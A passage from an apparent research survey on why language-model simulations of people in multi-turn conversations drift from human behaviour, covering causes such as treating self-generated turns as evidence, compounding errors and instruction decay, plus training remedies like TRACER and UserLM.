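The air-traffic experiment comes closest to such a curve, although it measured similarity to one real controller. Under the overloaded prompt, similarity fell early, so the gap was not constant. The gap then seems to have levelled off rather than kept growing, but one flight is not enough to exclude a slow further decline in similarity.

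## What makes a language model follow its own earlier turns?

How far a rollout drifts depends on how strongly the earlier turns influence each new one. The model receives the history as text, which may label the speakers but does not distinguish turns the real Jon wrote from turns the model generated. Researchers have proposed several ways this could make a simulated conversation drift from human behaviour.

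### Generated turns as evidence about the speaker

In a real conversation, each turn reveals something about its writer. If Jon has refused two requests, he is probably busy or annoyed, and a good predictor expects a third refusal. When a model simulates Jon, it makes the same inference from refusals that it generated by chance. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with a puzzle about two boxes.

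One box holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. It learns to predict a prize in whichever box is opened, which is correct when the expert chooses. When the model itself picks a box at random, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2.

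Let θ be the hidden fact, *a* the action and *o* the result. The model can update its estimate of θ in two ways (∝ means "is proportional to"):

- action as observation: *P*(θ | *a*, *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) *P*(*a* | θ) *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)
- action as intervention: *P*(θ | do(*a*), *o*) ∝ *P*(θ) *P*(*o* | θ, *a*)

The notation do(*a*) means that someone set *a* from outside, without knowing θ. The choice itself gives no evidence about θ, so the factor *P*(*a* | θ) disappears, but the result of the choice still counts as evidence.

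Ortega and colleagues also simulated a player with five slot machines, the best of which pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that treated its own choices as observations settled on a wrong machine in two of three 20-round runs. When it treated them as interventions, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

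Three runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic explains why this happens. Seeing the expert choose machine 3 multiplies the odds that it is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Seeing it fail to pay out multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. If the imitator applies both factors to its own choice, choosing machine 3 and losing doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best (6 × 1/3 = 2).

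For a language model, θ can be the writer's intention, mood or private knowledge. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be small when the rest of the text makes θ clear, and potentially large when the text is ambiguous.

For some simulations, however, it is correct to treat generated turns as evidence. Suppose a researcher wants a plausible brother and not the real Jon. This brother exists only in the text, so if his first message makes him obliging, later messages should be consistent with that. If the model's probabilities are right, treating his turns as evidence produces each kind of brother as often as he occurs in the population. Treating them as interventions would be a mistake, because the model would draw a new character at every turn. In the earlier example of agreeable and stubborn speakers, only 12.5% of the model's speakers would then give the same answer four times in a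 row, compared with 41% of real ones.

The inference misleads when θ is a fact outside the conversation, such as what the real Jon is like. Even then, it may do little harm while the model has no other information, since the model had no better guess. It does more harm when the model has to weigh real evidence against details it made up. Suppose a simulated customer makes up an order number, and the assistant finds no such order. The model should conclude that the number was wrong. But real customers who give a number have usually copied it from a receipt, so a model that treats its own message as a real customer's may insist that the number is right.

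The harmless case requires correct probabilities, and Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this with simple data. If the order of the data does not matter, a correct model's own samples should not change its predictions on average:

*P*(next value | data) = *P*(value *k* steps later | data)

In one experiment, models received 50 outcomes of a biased coin and generated either 25 or 100 more. Most models stayed within the expected range over 25 outcomes, with GPT-4 the main exception, but they left it more often over 100. GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, possibly because the two newer models had further training to follow instructions. The results do not carry over directly to simulated conversations, because the models are old and the order of turns matters in a conversation, unlike the order of coin flips. The experiment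 also shows only that the predictions shifted, which could have causes other than the models treating the samples as stronger evidence than they were.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the false inference in a small model. The model plays a game in which it has to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct position in every game, and the other five vary. The model trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code, so it learned that the padlock opens once a player has set the last switches. When it played alone, it predicted that its own guesses would open the padlock too.

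The researchers then trained the model further on its own games, with the failures labelled. Their measure of false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate hardly changed (16.3% before and 17.1% after). The model had learned that its own guesses were not evidence about the missing part of the code, but it had not learned that part. Douglas and colleagues argue that a larger model trained on the same records would have the same problem, because the records leave out what the experts knew. Their solution is harder to apply to conversation, because a simulated Mara, unlike a padlock, does not show whether a guess was right.

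### Errors that lead to more errors

A model may also repeat its mistakes because it has learned to continue the pattern of a text, and a text with many mistakes usually contains more later. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this by placing errors in a model's history as it kept a running sum. The model first receives a list that assigns a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 words. Each turn names one word, and the model adds that word's number to its total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong. Lower accuracy at turn 100 therefore means that the model is making new mistakes, not just carrying old ones forward.

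Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone reduces accuracy. Greater size largely removed this effect. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors.

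Qwen3 models that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. Asking other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes. The paper suggests that the Qwen3 models may have resisted this effect because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, and because the software deletes the model's earlier reasoning, so it reasons afresh at each turn. The Qwen3 models' reasoning also did not refer back to their earlier answers.

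In a related test, Gemma 3 12B received only its most recent turns as input. The fewer turns it received, the longer it remained accurate. This sliding window removes old errors but also shortens the input, so the test does not separate the two effects. The window works here because the task needs only the latest total. In a conversation, it would eventually remove earlier details, such as what Mara said about the stairs.

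A single error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number the records in a ledger, which it did for 8,000 steps without a mistake. Serval then added 10 to the number in one of the model's lines, and the model kept counting from the false number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true number came before each later message, the model returned to the true number within two steps in all 20 runs. Under the scoring rule of the running-sum experiment, every step after the false number would be correct, because each number is one higher than the last. Jon's invented promise to rent a van could persist in the same way until someone contradicts it.

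Such failures can also begin without an error in the model's own turns. In another of Serval's tests, irrelevant text before each step was enough to make the count go wrong in all 20 runs.

Unlike these tasks, most turns in a conversation have no correct answer, so a message that is too long or too friendly is not an error in the same sense. A person who has written three long messages will probably write a fourth, and a good simulator should continue such habits. Ignoring earlier answers seems to have helped the thinking models, but it would be a fault in a simulated speaker who has to remember what he promised.

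Experiments with assistants are closer to conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave five models tasks whose details arrived over several turns. It then replayed the same user messages, but replaced each model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. It rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions, but fell by 0.133 on tasks that involved writing code, perhaps because earlier drafts of code are useful.

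The shorter history does not explain the gain. In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues replaced each of the model's replies with either a single "Acknowledged" or enough repetitions of the word to match the original reply's word count. The gains were almost identical, at 0.069 and 0.068. Two other studies also found that removing a model's earlier replies can improve its performance. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models often do about as well without these replies, and that removing them partly restores performance in multi-turn mathematics. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), hiding the replies during dialogues about videos raised accuracy before the final turn by 6 to 11 percentage points.

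The content of a model's earlier replies can therefore harm its later ones. But all three studies remove these replies or replace them with filler, and they measure task success. Replacing four of a simulated Jon's replies with "Acknowledged" would not make the simulation more like Jon.

### Repetition that reinforces itself

Copying is a simpler explanation, because it requires no inference about the speaker and no mistakes. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated a sentence up to 100 times in a model's input and measured the probability the model gave each word. After one occurrence, more than 90% of the words became more probable. Further repetitions raised the probabilities until they reached a ceiling. This happened even with strings of random words, which contain no intelligible information about a speaker.

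Sentences that started out more probable also became repetitive faster. This affects rollouts because a model tends to write sentences to which it assigns high probability. If it always chooses the most probable next word, it can get stuck in a loop, whereas people almost never write the same sentence twice in a row (0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text that Xu and colleagues used). Simulators commonly sample the next word randomly instead, which makes such loops less likely.

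The model in this experiment had 750 million parameters and had not been trained as a chatbot, and the researchers inserted the repetitions themselves. There seem to be no newer direct tests. The experiment also covered only exact repetition, while a simulated speaker may repeat a tone, an opening phrase or a message length without repeating any sentence. The closest example from a conversation is the air-traffic controller who became more likely to say "Roger" again after saying it once.

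### Weakening of the initial instruction

A simulated speaker may also drift because the instructions describing the person lose influence. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French". For each round, they replaced one copy's message with a test question and had a program check whether the other copy's answer still followed its instruction. Across 200 conversations, the copies followed their own instructions less as the rounds went on and began to follow their partner's.

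The proposed cause is attention, the calculation that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one. In a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the initial instruction stayed about level while the model wrote a turn, but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the language model's own words stay within the range of internal representations that the instruction set up, while the partner's words widen that range and so dilute the instruction. If this is right, a human partner would weaken the instruction just as a simulated one does.

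They acknowledge that the fall in attention only coincided with the drift. When they forced the model to give the instruction more attention, it followed the instruction better but became somewhat less accurate on a knowledge test. This is evidence that attention plays a role, but it doesn't show that attention caused the original drift. The running-sum experiment also suggests that the weakening is not inevitable. The word list appeared only at the start, yet the largest models still used it almost perfectly after 100 turns when the history contained no errors.

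Newer models still drift from their personas. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models play students with ADHD in conversations of 28 turns. Four models rated the student's symptoms after every four turns. Repeating the full description of the student reduced the rate of drift by 35% to 38%. The remaining drift might have a cause other than the loss of the instruction, or it might remain because the software showed the repeated description for only one reply at a time. The study also had no version with human turns, so it can't separate the effect of a weaker instruction from the influence of the model's own text.

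### Return to the assistant's manner

An assistant model simulating Jon may make his first message slightly too polite and complete. The history then looks a little like a conversation with an assistant, so the model continues in that style, and each message strengthens the resemblance. This drift would combine copying earlier messages with inferring who is speaking.

The evidence for this feedback is indirect. *Persistent Personas?* found that over long dialogues, models given a persona became more like the same models without one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a 2024 study by Yan and colleagues in which models gradually lost track of users' constraints and returned to their default way of answering. Neither result shows that the assistant-like turns already in the history caused the change, because the same thing would happen if the instructions lost their influence and the models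 fell back on their trained manner.

A direct test would be to rewrite Jon's real messages in an assistant's style, keeping their content and length, and compare what the model writes next with what it writes after the originals. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* did something similar with role-playing characters, but there seems to be no comparable experiment with simulations of real people.

### What replacing the generated turns would reveal

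These explanations predict different results for an experiment that replaces the simulated speaker's earlier turns with human turns of the same length, either from the real person or from someone else in the same role.

| Explanation | Real person's turns | Another person's turns |
|---|---|---|
| Turns as evidence about the speaker | false inference disappears | false inference remains, because the turns describe someone else |
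| Errors that lead to more errors | effect disappears if the turns contain no such errors | same |
| Self-reinforcing repetition | effect weakens, because human sentences are usually less probable to the model | same |
| Weakening of the instruction | effect remains | effect remains |
| Return to the assistant's manner | feedback disappears, but any difference at the first turn remains | same |

If drift continues at the same rate after both replacements, the most likely cause is that the instruction's effect weakened. If only the real person's turns reduce drift, the model was probably making inferences about the wrong person. If both replacements reduce it equally, the cause could be errors, repetition or the assistant's manner. To separate these, a researcher would need to edit the generated turns, for instance by rewording repeated phrases without changing the style, or by making the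 style less like an assistant's without changing the facts.

Existing results allow only a partial comparison of these effects. He et al. found almost no difference between real and self-generated passages of equal length, so none of the effects can have been strong for that model over about 60 words. In DEBATE, simulated messages became longer when generated chats replaced real ones as context, as expected if the model was copying earlier turns or returning to the assistant's manner. But the generated chats were also longer than the real ones, so the instruction's weaker influence could have contributed.

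In the air-traffic experiment, the model did worse with a history full of "Roger" than with the real controller's history. The "Roger" history was shorter, so greater length cannot explain the difference. Repetition is the more natural explanation, though the model could also have inferred that this controller rarely says anything else.

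## How do simulated conversations differ from human ones as they go on?

Simulated conversations can grow less like human ones because the simulated speaker changes, or because people change and the simulated speaker does not. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) shows the second pattern in a game where one player describes one of 20 geometric figures and the partner has to pick it out. The study compared 42 human pairs with 45 pairs of GPT-5 models. The figures recur, so human pairs soon shorten "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" to "the dinosaur". GPT-5's descriptions started long and stayed long. Over the whole game, its turns averaged about 57 words, compared with 7 for people.

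GPT-5 was playing the game itself, not imitating anyone, but a simulated speaker with a fixed, wordy style would fall behind people in the same way. A transcript can therefore become less humanlike from turn to turn even if the model's earlier turns don't affect its later ones.

### Too cooperative and too consistent

In real meetings, people misunderstand each other, dodge questions and wander off the subject. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, tested whether models reproduce this behaviour. They took 300 excerpts from debates and from business, academic and government meetings. A model received 30 real turns, a summary of what came before them and a description of the participants. It then wrote the next 30 turns for all the participants.

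OpenAI's o4-mini looked for ten kinds of behaviour in the real and simulated continuations. The first five in the table count as inconsistent and the last five as uncollaborative. The figures are averages per 30 turns. Both versions of GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time.

| Behaviour | Meaning | People | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | contradicts the speaker's own earlier words or description | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
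| Factual inaccuracy | states something false | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Misunderstanding | misreads what someone else said | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Redundant information | adds length but little content | 0.38 | 1.46 | 2.44 |
| Repetition | needlessly repeats an earlier point | 0.71 | 1.07 | 3.76 |
| Persistent disagreement | keeps objecting despite consensus or evidence | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Interruption | cuts someone off | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
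| Off topic | leaves the subject | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Under-answering | evades a question | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Unclear intent | leaves the speaker's position vague | 1.35 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

Excluding redundancy and repetition, people showed about 4.5 of these behaviours in 30 turns and GPT-4.1 showed about 0.5. The human figure is probably somewhat too high. In a sample that five people also annotated, o4-mini found 42 turns with unclear intent, compared with the annotators' average of about 10, and 38 evasive answers, compared with about 17. But it also missed most of the interruptions. Correcting these errors would narrow the gap but not close it, since GPT-4.1 scored zero on all three behaviours.

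The researchers also varied how many turns the model wrote per request. With 30 turns per request, the model writes one continuous script. With one turn per request, it receives its instructions and the conversation so far again before every turn. Either way, the model's own turns make up none of the history at the first new turn and 29 of 59 turns (49%) at the last.

The next table gives o4-mini's ratings, from 1 to 10, of the consistency and collaborativeness of whole continuations. Human continuations scored 5.2 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness.

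| Model | 1 turn per call | 5 turns per call | 30 turns per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.2, 8.6 | 9.6, 9.6 | 9.5, 9.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.2, 9.2 | 9.7, 9.8 | 9.8, 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.8, 9.9 | 9.8, 9.9 | – |

When the two OpenAI models wrote one turn per call, their scores moved closer to the human scores, but largely because they became more repetitive and redundant. Most of the other behaviours remained rare. Claude Opus 4 did not become repetitive, and it stayed almost perfectly consistent and cooperative.

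GPT-4.1's excess repetition came mainly from the debates. In one debate collection, the model repeated itself 2.06 times per continuation, compared with 0.54 for people, but in the business and academic meetings it repeated itself less than people did. Some repetition is normal. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that people repeated 38.8% of the parts of their request in a set of conversations with assistants.

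When the researchers listed the ten behaviours and asked the models to match their frequency in the real history, the models overdid them. With one turn per call, GPT-4.1's consistency score fell to 1.3, far below the human level, but with 30 turns per call it stayed at 9.3. This is probably because a model that reads the list before every turn tends to act on it every time, whereas people behave this way only occasionally. In one of GPT-5.1's continuations, a student wrongly thinks the professor is suggesting a change to a quantity. The professor says no, and then another student makes the same mistake.

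Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human meetings brought GPT-4.1's overall scores to 5.3 and 5.7, almost exactly the human values. This match is misleading because the fine-tuned model repeated itself five times as often as people did. In one of its meetings, a manager and two designers eventually just agreed with each other, a few words at a time. Discouraging the model from reusing words from the last five turns helped only a little.

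These results come from one model writing every speaker, but simulated users were also repetitive and excessively cooperative in a smaller test where a model wrote only the user's side. GPT-4.1 took over from the user in 25 long conversations with chatbots, and a separately instructed chatbot replied. The simulated users repeated themselves 1.36 times per continuation, compared with 0.60 for real users. The eight behaviours other than repetition and redundancy occurred a total of 0.2 times per continuation, compared with 3.4 for real users.

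Kamoi and colleagues do not break their counts down by turn, so the lack of misunderstandings and evasions in simulated conversations could be constant or could grow as the conversations go on. Repetition is more likely to grow, because earlier repetition can make later repetition more likely.

### How user and assistant influence each other

*PRISM-X* follows conversations turn by turn. GPT-4o simulated each of 530 real participants, using their demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and preferences, and talked to the same assistants they had. For the analysis of mutual influence, these assistants were two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so different models wrote the simulated user's messages and the assistant's. GPT-5.4 graded each message from 1 to 10 for sycophancy and for relationship-seeking, which includes asking for the assistant's opinions and building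 rapport.

The gap in relationship-seeking was present from the opening message, where 53% of human messages received the lowest possible score, compared with 1% of simulated ones. The topics also differed from the start. Simulated users favoured stock debates such as universal basic income, while only real users raised very recent events and certain politically sensitive topics, such as abortion.

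Simulated and real users both scored the minimum for sycophancy in their opening messages, because the assistant had not yet said anything for them to agree with. A gap appeared at the second message and widened as simulated users became steadily more sycophantic while real users changed only slightly.

To measure how the two sides affected each other, the researchers fitted two equations. Leaving out the terms for the participant and the version of the assistant, they are

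user(*t*) = constant + *b*₁ × assistant(*t* − 1) + *c* × user(*t* − 1)

assistant(*t*) = constant + *b*₂ × user(*t*) + *d* × assistant(*t* − 1)

Here user(*t*) is the score of the user's message in round *t*, and assistant(*t*) is the score of the reply to it. The equations have the same form for both traits but separate coefficients.

| Coefficient | Sycophancy, real users | Sycophancy, simulated users | Relationship-seeking, real users | Relationship-seeking, simulated users |
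|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to user (*b*₁) | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.074 | −0.016 |
| User to assistant (*b*₂) | 0.151 | −0.084 | 0.139 | −0.084 |
| User's own past (*c*) | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.581 |

A coefficient is the average difference in one score that goes with a one-point difference in another, holding the remaining score in the equation constant. When a user's message is three points more sycophantic, the assistant's reply is on average about 0.45 points more sycophantic if the user is real and about 0.25 points less sycophantic if the user is simulated.

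In human conversations, user messages and replies influence each other positively, but the effect is weak and soon fades. One extra point in a user's message adds 0.151 points to the reply, which in turn adds only about 0.009 points (0.151 × 0.057) to the user's next message.

Despite the negative path, replies to simulated users were 0.41 points more sycophantic than replies to real ones across all the assistants in the study. The users' own scores also differed, with about 90% of real users scoring 1 for their whole conversation and simulated users averaging 3.4. An assistant might respond to a little praise with more warmth and to constant praise with less. The two coefficients would then differ even if the assistant followed the same rule for real and simulated users.

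The coefficient of 0.581 measures how strongly a simulated user's relationship-seeking persists from one message to the next. If it is one point higher than the equation would otherwise predict, 0.58 points of the excess remain in the next message and about 0.2 points three messages later. For real users, only about 0.03 points remain by then. The assistant's behaviour had no clear effect on the simulated user's relationship-seeking, since its coefficient of −0.016 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

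The simulated user looks like it is following its own earlier messages, but there are other possible explanations. For every new message, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to reflect the participant's traits and preferences, which could keep its manner steady even if earlier messages had no influence. The equations also do not include the conversation's subject. If a simulated user is warm throughout a conversation about loneliness and cool throughout one about tax, each message will predict the next even if neither affects the other. The researchers looked for stable differences between conversations and found almost none, but in conversations this short, such differences are hard to distinguish from carry-over between messages.

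### Growing sameness

When models play every participant, the most visible change is that the messages become more alike. Bian, Han and colleagues generated 4,400 group chats with eight models for *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025). In each chat, one model played between 2 and 32 people, who took turns in a fixed order and wrote two or three sentences at a time. They used the same kind of score as in DEBATE to measure how similar the messages were in meaning.

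Over the first 30 messages of the simulated chats, later messages resembled each other more than earlier ones did. The paper calls this a "hollow spiral", in which the group keeps returning to the same themes without developing them. In one example, somebody mentions a park in the first message, and the others keep talking about picnics and relaxing there without suggesting another place. Keywords from roughly the first seven turns also kept more of their importance than they did in human chats. The difference was smaller for the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, at least for keywords from the first message.

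Bian and colleagues compared the average similarity of consecutive messages with that in two collections of human chats, and all eight models scored higher than people. But they show the rise over 30 turns only for the simulated chats. The human chats would have been a poor match for that analysis, because they average only about 15 messages in one collection and 22 in the other, and involve two people rather than groups. Part of the difference in average similarity may come from message length, since the models' two or three full sentences leave more room for overlap than a short human reply.

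In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025) compared 200 recorded telephone calls between strangers with calls that four models wrote on the same topics, for speakers of the same age, sex and education. They measured alignment, the tendency of speakers to reuse each other's words, sentence structures and ideas. Alignment was higher overall in the simulated calls, and it rose from the earlier to the later part of a call. In the human calls it tended to fall, although the pattern was less clear for individual words.

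This is the most direct evidence that simulated conversations grow more uniform while human ones do not. However, the prompts told the models to make the call last 50 turns and not to end it too soon, so some of the late similarity may be padding to reach that length. Two of the models also wrote each call all at once, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote theirs turn by turn.

Whether rising similarity between speakers is unlike human behaviour depends on what people do in the same situation. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) analyses 650 calls from the same collection and finds that people adopt their partner's sentence structures. This is compatible with alignment falling towards the end of a call. In the picture game, people's labels became more alike over time, and the effect was specific to the partner. GPT-5's wording overlapped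 almost completely from the first round, and just as much between models from different pairs, so the overlap did not depend on a shared conversation.

In the extreme case, a simulated conversation stops developing. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that 35 of 50 conversations between two models fell into loops within 25 turns, with each model repeating the other's last message. Some loops began early and others near the end. The study did not include human conversations for comparison, but people seldom copy each other's messages turn after turn.

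### How much comes from the generated history?

The differences vary in when they appear and in who wrote the other side.

| Difference from people | Other side written by | Gap at the start | Change over the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few misunderstandings and evasions | mostly the same model | unknown | unknown |
| More relationship-seeking | a separate assistant | yes | stays high |
| More sycophancy | a separate assistant | none possible | gap widens |
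| Greater similarity in group chats | the same model | unknown | similarity rises, but without a human curve |
| Greater alignment in phone calls | the same model | unknown | gap widens |

None of these studies changes who wrote the earlier turns while keeping everything else the same. Earlier generated turns cannot explain the relationship-seeking in a simulated user's opening message. They may explain part of the later rise in sycophancy, but an assistant model also has more to praise as the conversation goes on. When the same model writes every speaker, the similarity could come from the model reading its own text or from the model writing similar things in every role. The excessive agreement in DEBATE's simulated groups could also have either cause.

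One experiment suggests that conditioning on earlier turns is only part of the reason simulated conversations become repetitive. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), removing the models' memory of earlier rounds made their vocabulary more varied but their meaning less varied. If reading old messages were the main cause of the repetition, removing them should have made both more varied. Without a memory, the models apparently kept returning to the same ideas in different words. The experiment has no human baseline, so it doesn't show how much more repetitive the models are than people.

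*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) pairs each discussion among 25 simulated people with a control run in which each of them sees only their own earlier replies. This separates the influence of the group from what the same models do alone, but it does not isolate the effect of a model reading its own earlier text, because the models do that in both runs.

The meeting excerpts would allow a more direct test because all 60 real turns are available. A model could write turn 60 once after the 59 real turns and once after 30 real turns followed by 29 of its own.

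## What reduces the loss?

A method that reduces drift would make a turn 60 written after 29 of the model's own turns almost as human-like as one written after real turns. A method can also improve both versions equally, which makes the simulator more human-like throughout but leaves the gap between them unchanged. Most papers report only the total improvement, so separating these two effects takes some work.

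### Training on the simulator's own histories

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human turns adjusts a model to minimise

−Σ log *p*(*u*ₜ | *h*ₜ),

where *u*ₜ is a real turn and *h*ₜ is the real conversation before it. If a simulated Jon has just promised to rent a van, no term in the sum depends on what he writes next. More training data can make such odd turns rarer, but it adds no terms of the missing kind. In DEBATE, the newer experiments with SFT reduced errors after both kinds of history, yet the errors remained larger after generated ones.

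The obvious solution is to train the simulator on histories it has produced, but this requires knowing what a person would have written next. In DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, an expert supplies the answer. The learner runs on its own, the expert gives the correct action for each situation it reached, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. After several rounds, the training data cover the situations the learner gets into. If the expert can recover from any mistake with limited additional loss, the total loss grows in proportion to the length of the task rather than its square.

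In the piano conversation, the expert would be Jon. He would have to read a chat in which he has promised a van, accept the promise as his own, and write his next message. He would have to write new replies for each round of training, because the retrained simulator would produce new histories.

Scheduled sampling takes less work because it reuses the original text. Bengio and colleagues replaced some of the true previous words with the model's own predictions, rarely at the start of training and more often later. The target was still the next word of the original, even if it no longer fitted. Applied to whole turns, this method would put Jon's invented promise in the history and then train the model to write Mara's real answer about the stairs. If many turns in the history have no bearing on the target, the model predicts best by ignoring them. A simulator that learned to do this would hardly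 drift, because its own turns would barely affect it, but it would be poor at conversation for the same reason.

Reinforcement learning scores conversations that the simulator has completed itself, so the simulator trains on its own histories and needs no target text. The difficulty is in defining a score that measures how closely the simulator resembles a person.

### TRACER: rewarding the course of a conversation

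In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained simulated customers who message car dealers, clinics and other merchants with questions through a mobile app. A customer "converts" by giving contact details, such as a phone number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a short reason and an intent score for every customer message in the real chats. The score runs from 0 (the customer has left) to 5 (the customer gives contact details), with 1 for a refusal and 3 for a simple question.

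The simulator first learned to write the reason, the score and the message through supervised fine-tuning on 6,312 chats. It then trained on rollouts based on another 1,728 chats, with eight rollouts from each starting point. In each rollout, the simulator received a customer's profile and the assistant's first message, then talked to a fixed assistant until it converted, left or reached 15 turns.

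The next step uses dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition, to compare the intent scores in each rollout with those of the real customer. The method lets one turn match several neighbouring turns as long as the order stays the same. A strict turn-by-turn comparison would penalise a simulated customer who takes one message longer to reach the same decision. Suppose the real scores are 3, 4, 5 and a rollout has 3, 3, 4, 5. Both of its 3s match the real 3, so the alignment distance *D*, the sum of the differences between matched scores, is 0. For a rollout of 3, 2, 1, the smallest possible *D* is 0 + 2 + 4 = 6.

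With *T* for the number of turns in the real chat and *T*\* for the number in the rollout, the reward for the trajectory is

exp[−(*D* + |*T*\* − *T*|)/*T*].

This gives 0.72 for the rollout that is one turn too long and 0.14 for the one that goes the wrong way. A rollout whose intent stays nearly constant while the real customer's changes gets only a fifth of this reward, because the simulator could otherwise increase this reward by keeping the intent constant. The trajectory counts for 30% of the total reward, a correct final score for 50% and correct formatting for 20%. The totals for the two rollouts are about 0.92 and 0.24.

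Training then reinforces the rollouts that score above the average of their group of eight and suppresses the others. Finally, it adjusts the strength of this signal for each turn by how far that turn and later ones deviate from the real trajectory. Turns that lead to deviations receive up to 20% less reinforcement in a good rollout and up to 20% more suppression in a bad one. Even the first turn of 3, 2, 1, which matched exactly, would get about 12% more suppression because the later turns deviated.

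Chen and colleagues tested the simulator in full rollouts, starting from the profiles of 3,866 other customers. In the table, accuracy is the share of simulated customers who made the same final decision as the real customer, and F1 accounts for both missed and false conversions. Group error is the average difference between real and simulated conversion rates in groups of about five similar customers.

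| Version | Converted | Accuracy | F1 | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 51.2% | – | – | – |
| SFT only | 12.2% | 57.6% | 33.2 | 0.398 |
| Without multi-turn reinforcement learning | 52.8% | 74.3% | 75.3 | 0.218 |
| Without the trajectory reward | 52.8% | 77.4% | 78.3 | 0.187 |
| Without the adjustment for each turn | 49.5% | 78.7% | 78.8 | 0.181 |
| Full method | 50.3% | 79.0% | 79.4 | 0.166 |

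General models instructed to act as customers converted between 5.8% and 79.7% of the time, with accuracies between 50% and 59%. The full method did far better, but most of its improvement over SFT remained in a version without multi-turn reinforcement learning, which apparently kept only single-turn reinforcement learning. The multi-turn part added about five points of accuracy and reduced the group error by about a quarter.

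The low conversion rate after SFT may also have a simpler cause than the simulator running on its own output. The researchers balanced the test set so that about half of the real customers converted. If conversions were rarer in the training chats, a simulator that imitated those chats well would also convert less often. The test customers were also unusually predictable because the researchers preferred groups whose members tended to make the same decision.

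In a separate test, annotators compared a real and a simulated chat for the same profile and tried to pick the human. They were right more than 98% of the time for general models, 61.8% for the SFT-only simulator and 49.5% for the full method, where guessing would give 50%. The SFT-only simulator therefore wrote fairly convincing chats, even though it rarely made the decision that half of the real customers made. Excessive cooperation remained common. Annotators noticed it in 30.4% of chats after SFT alone and 27.2% with the full method.

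The simulator also trained with one assistant that follows a standard procedure. With seven other assistants, its customers converted about 50% of the time on average, compared with about 39% for people playing the same kinds of customers. The role-players were not real customers, so neither figure is a perfect standard, but the difference suggests that the close match in conversion rates may not hold with other assistants. All these scores describe whole chats, so they don't measure whether the simulator became less human from turn to turn.

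### From UserLM to UserLM-2.0

Naous and colleagues trained UserLM, released in October 2025, with SFT alone. In training, they brought it closer to human text by starting from a base model, which has not yet been trained as an assistant, and by giving the simulator a general description of what the user wants. On conversations from a collection it had not trained on, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 36.3 for an assistant model of the same size instructed to act as a user. UserLM's opening messages also had as varied a vocabulary as those of real users (94.55% compared with 94.01%).

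These results concern single turns. Even the tests of whether UserLM stays in its role use a prepared question and answer followed by one generated turn. The results show that UserLM starts closer to human behaviour, but not how it behaves after several turns of its own.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* tests UserLM in rollouts and introduces its successor, UserLM-2.0, which came out in October 2026. Training again starts with SFT, but then continues with reinforcement learning on conversations of up to five user turns with the assistant model Qwen3.5-9B. The reward is

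quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

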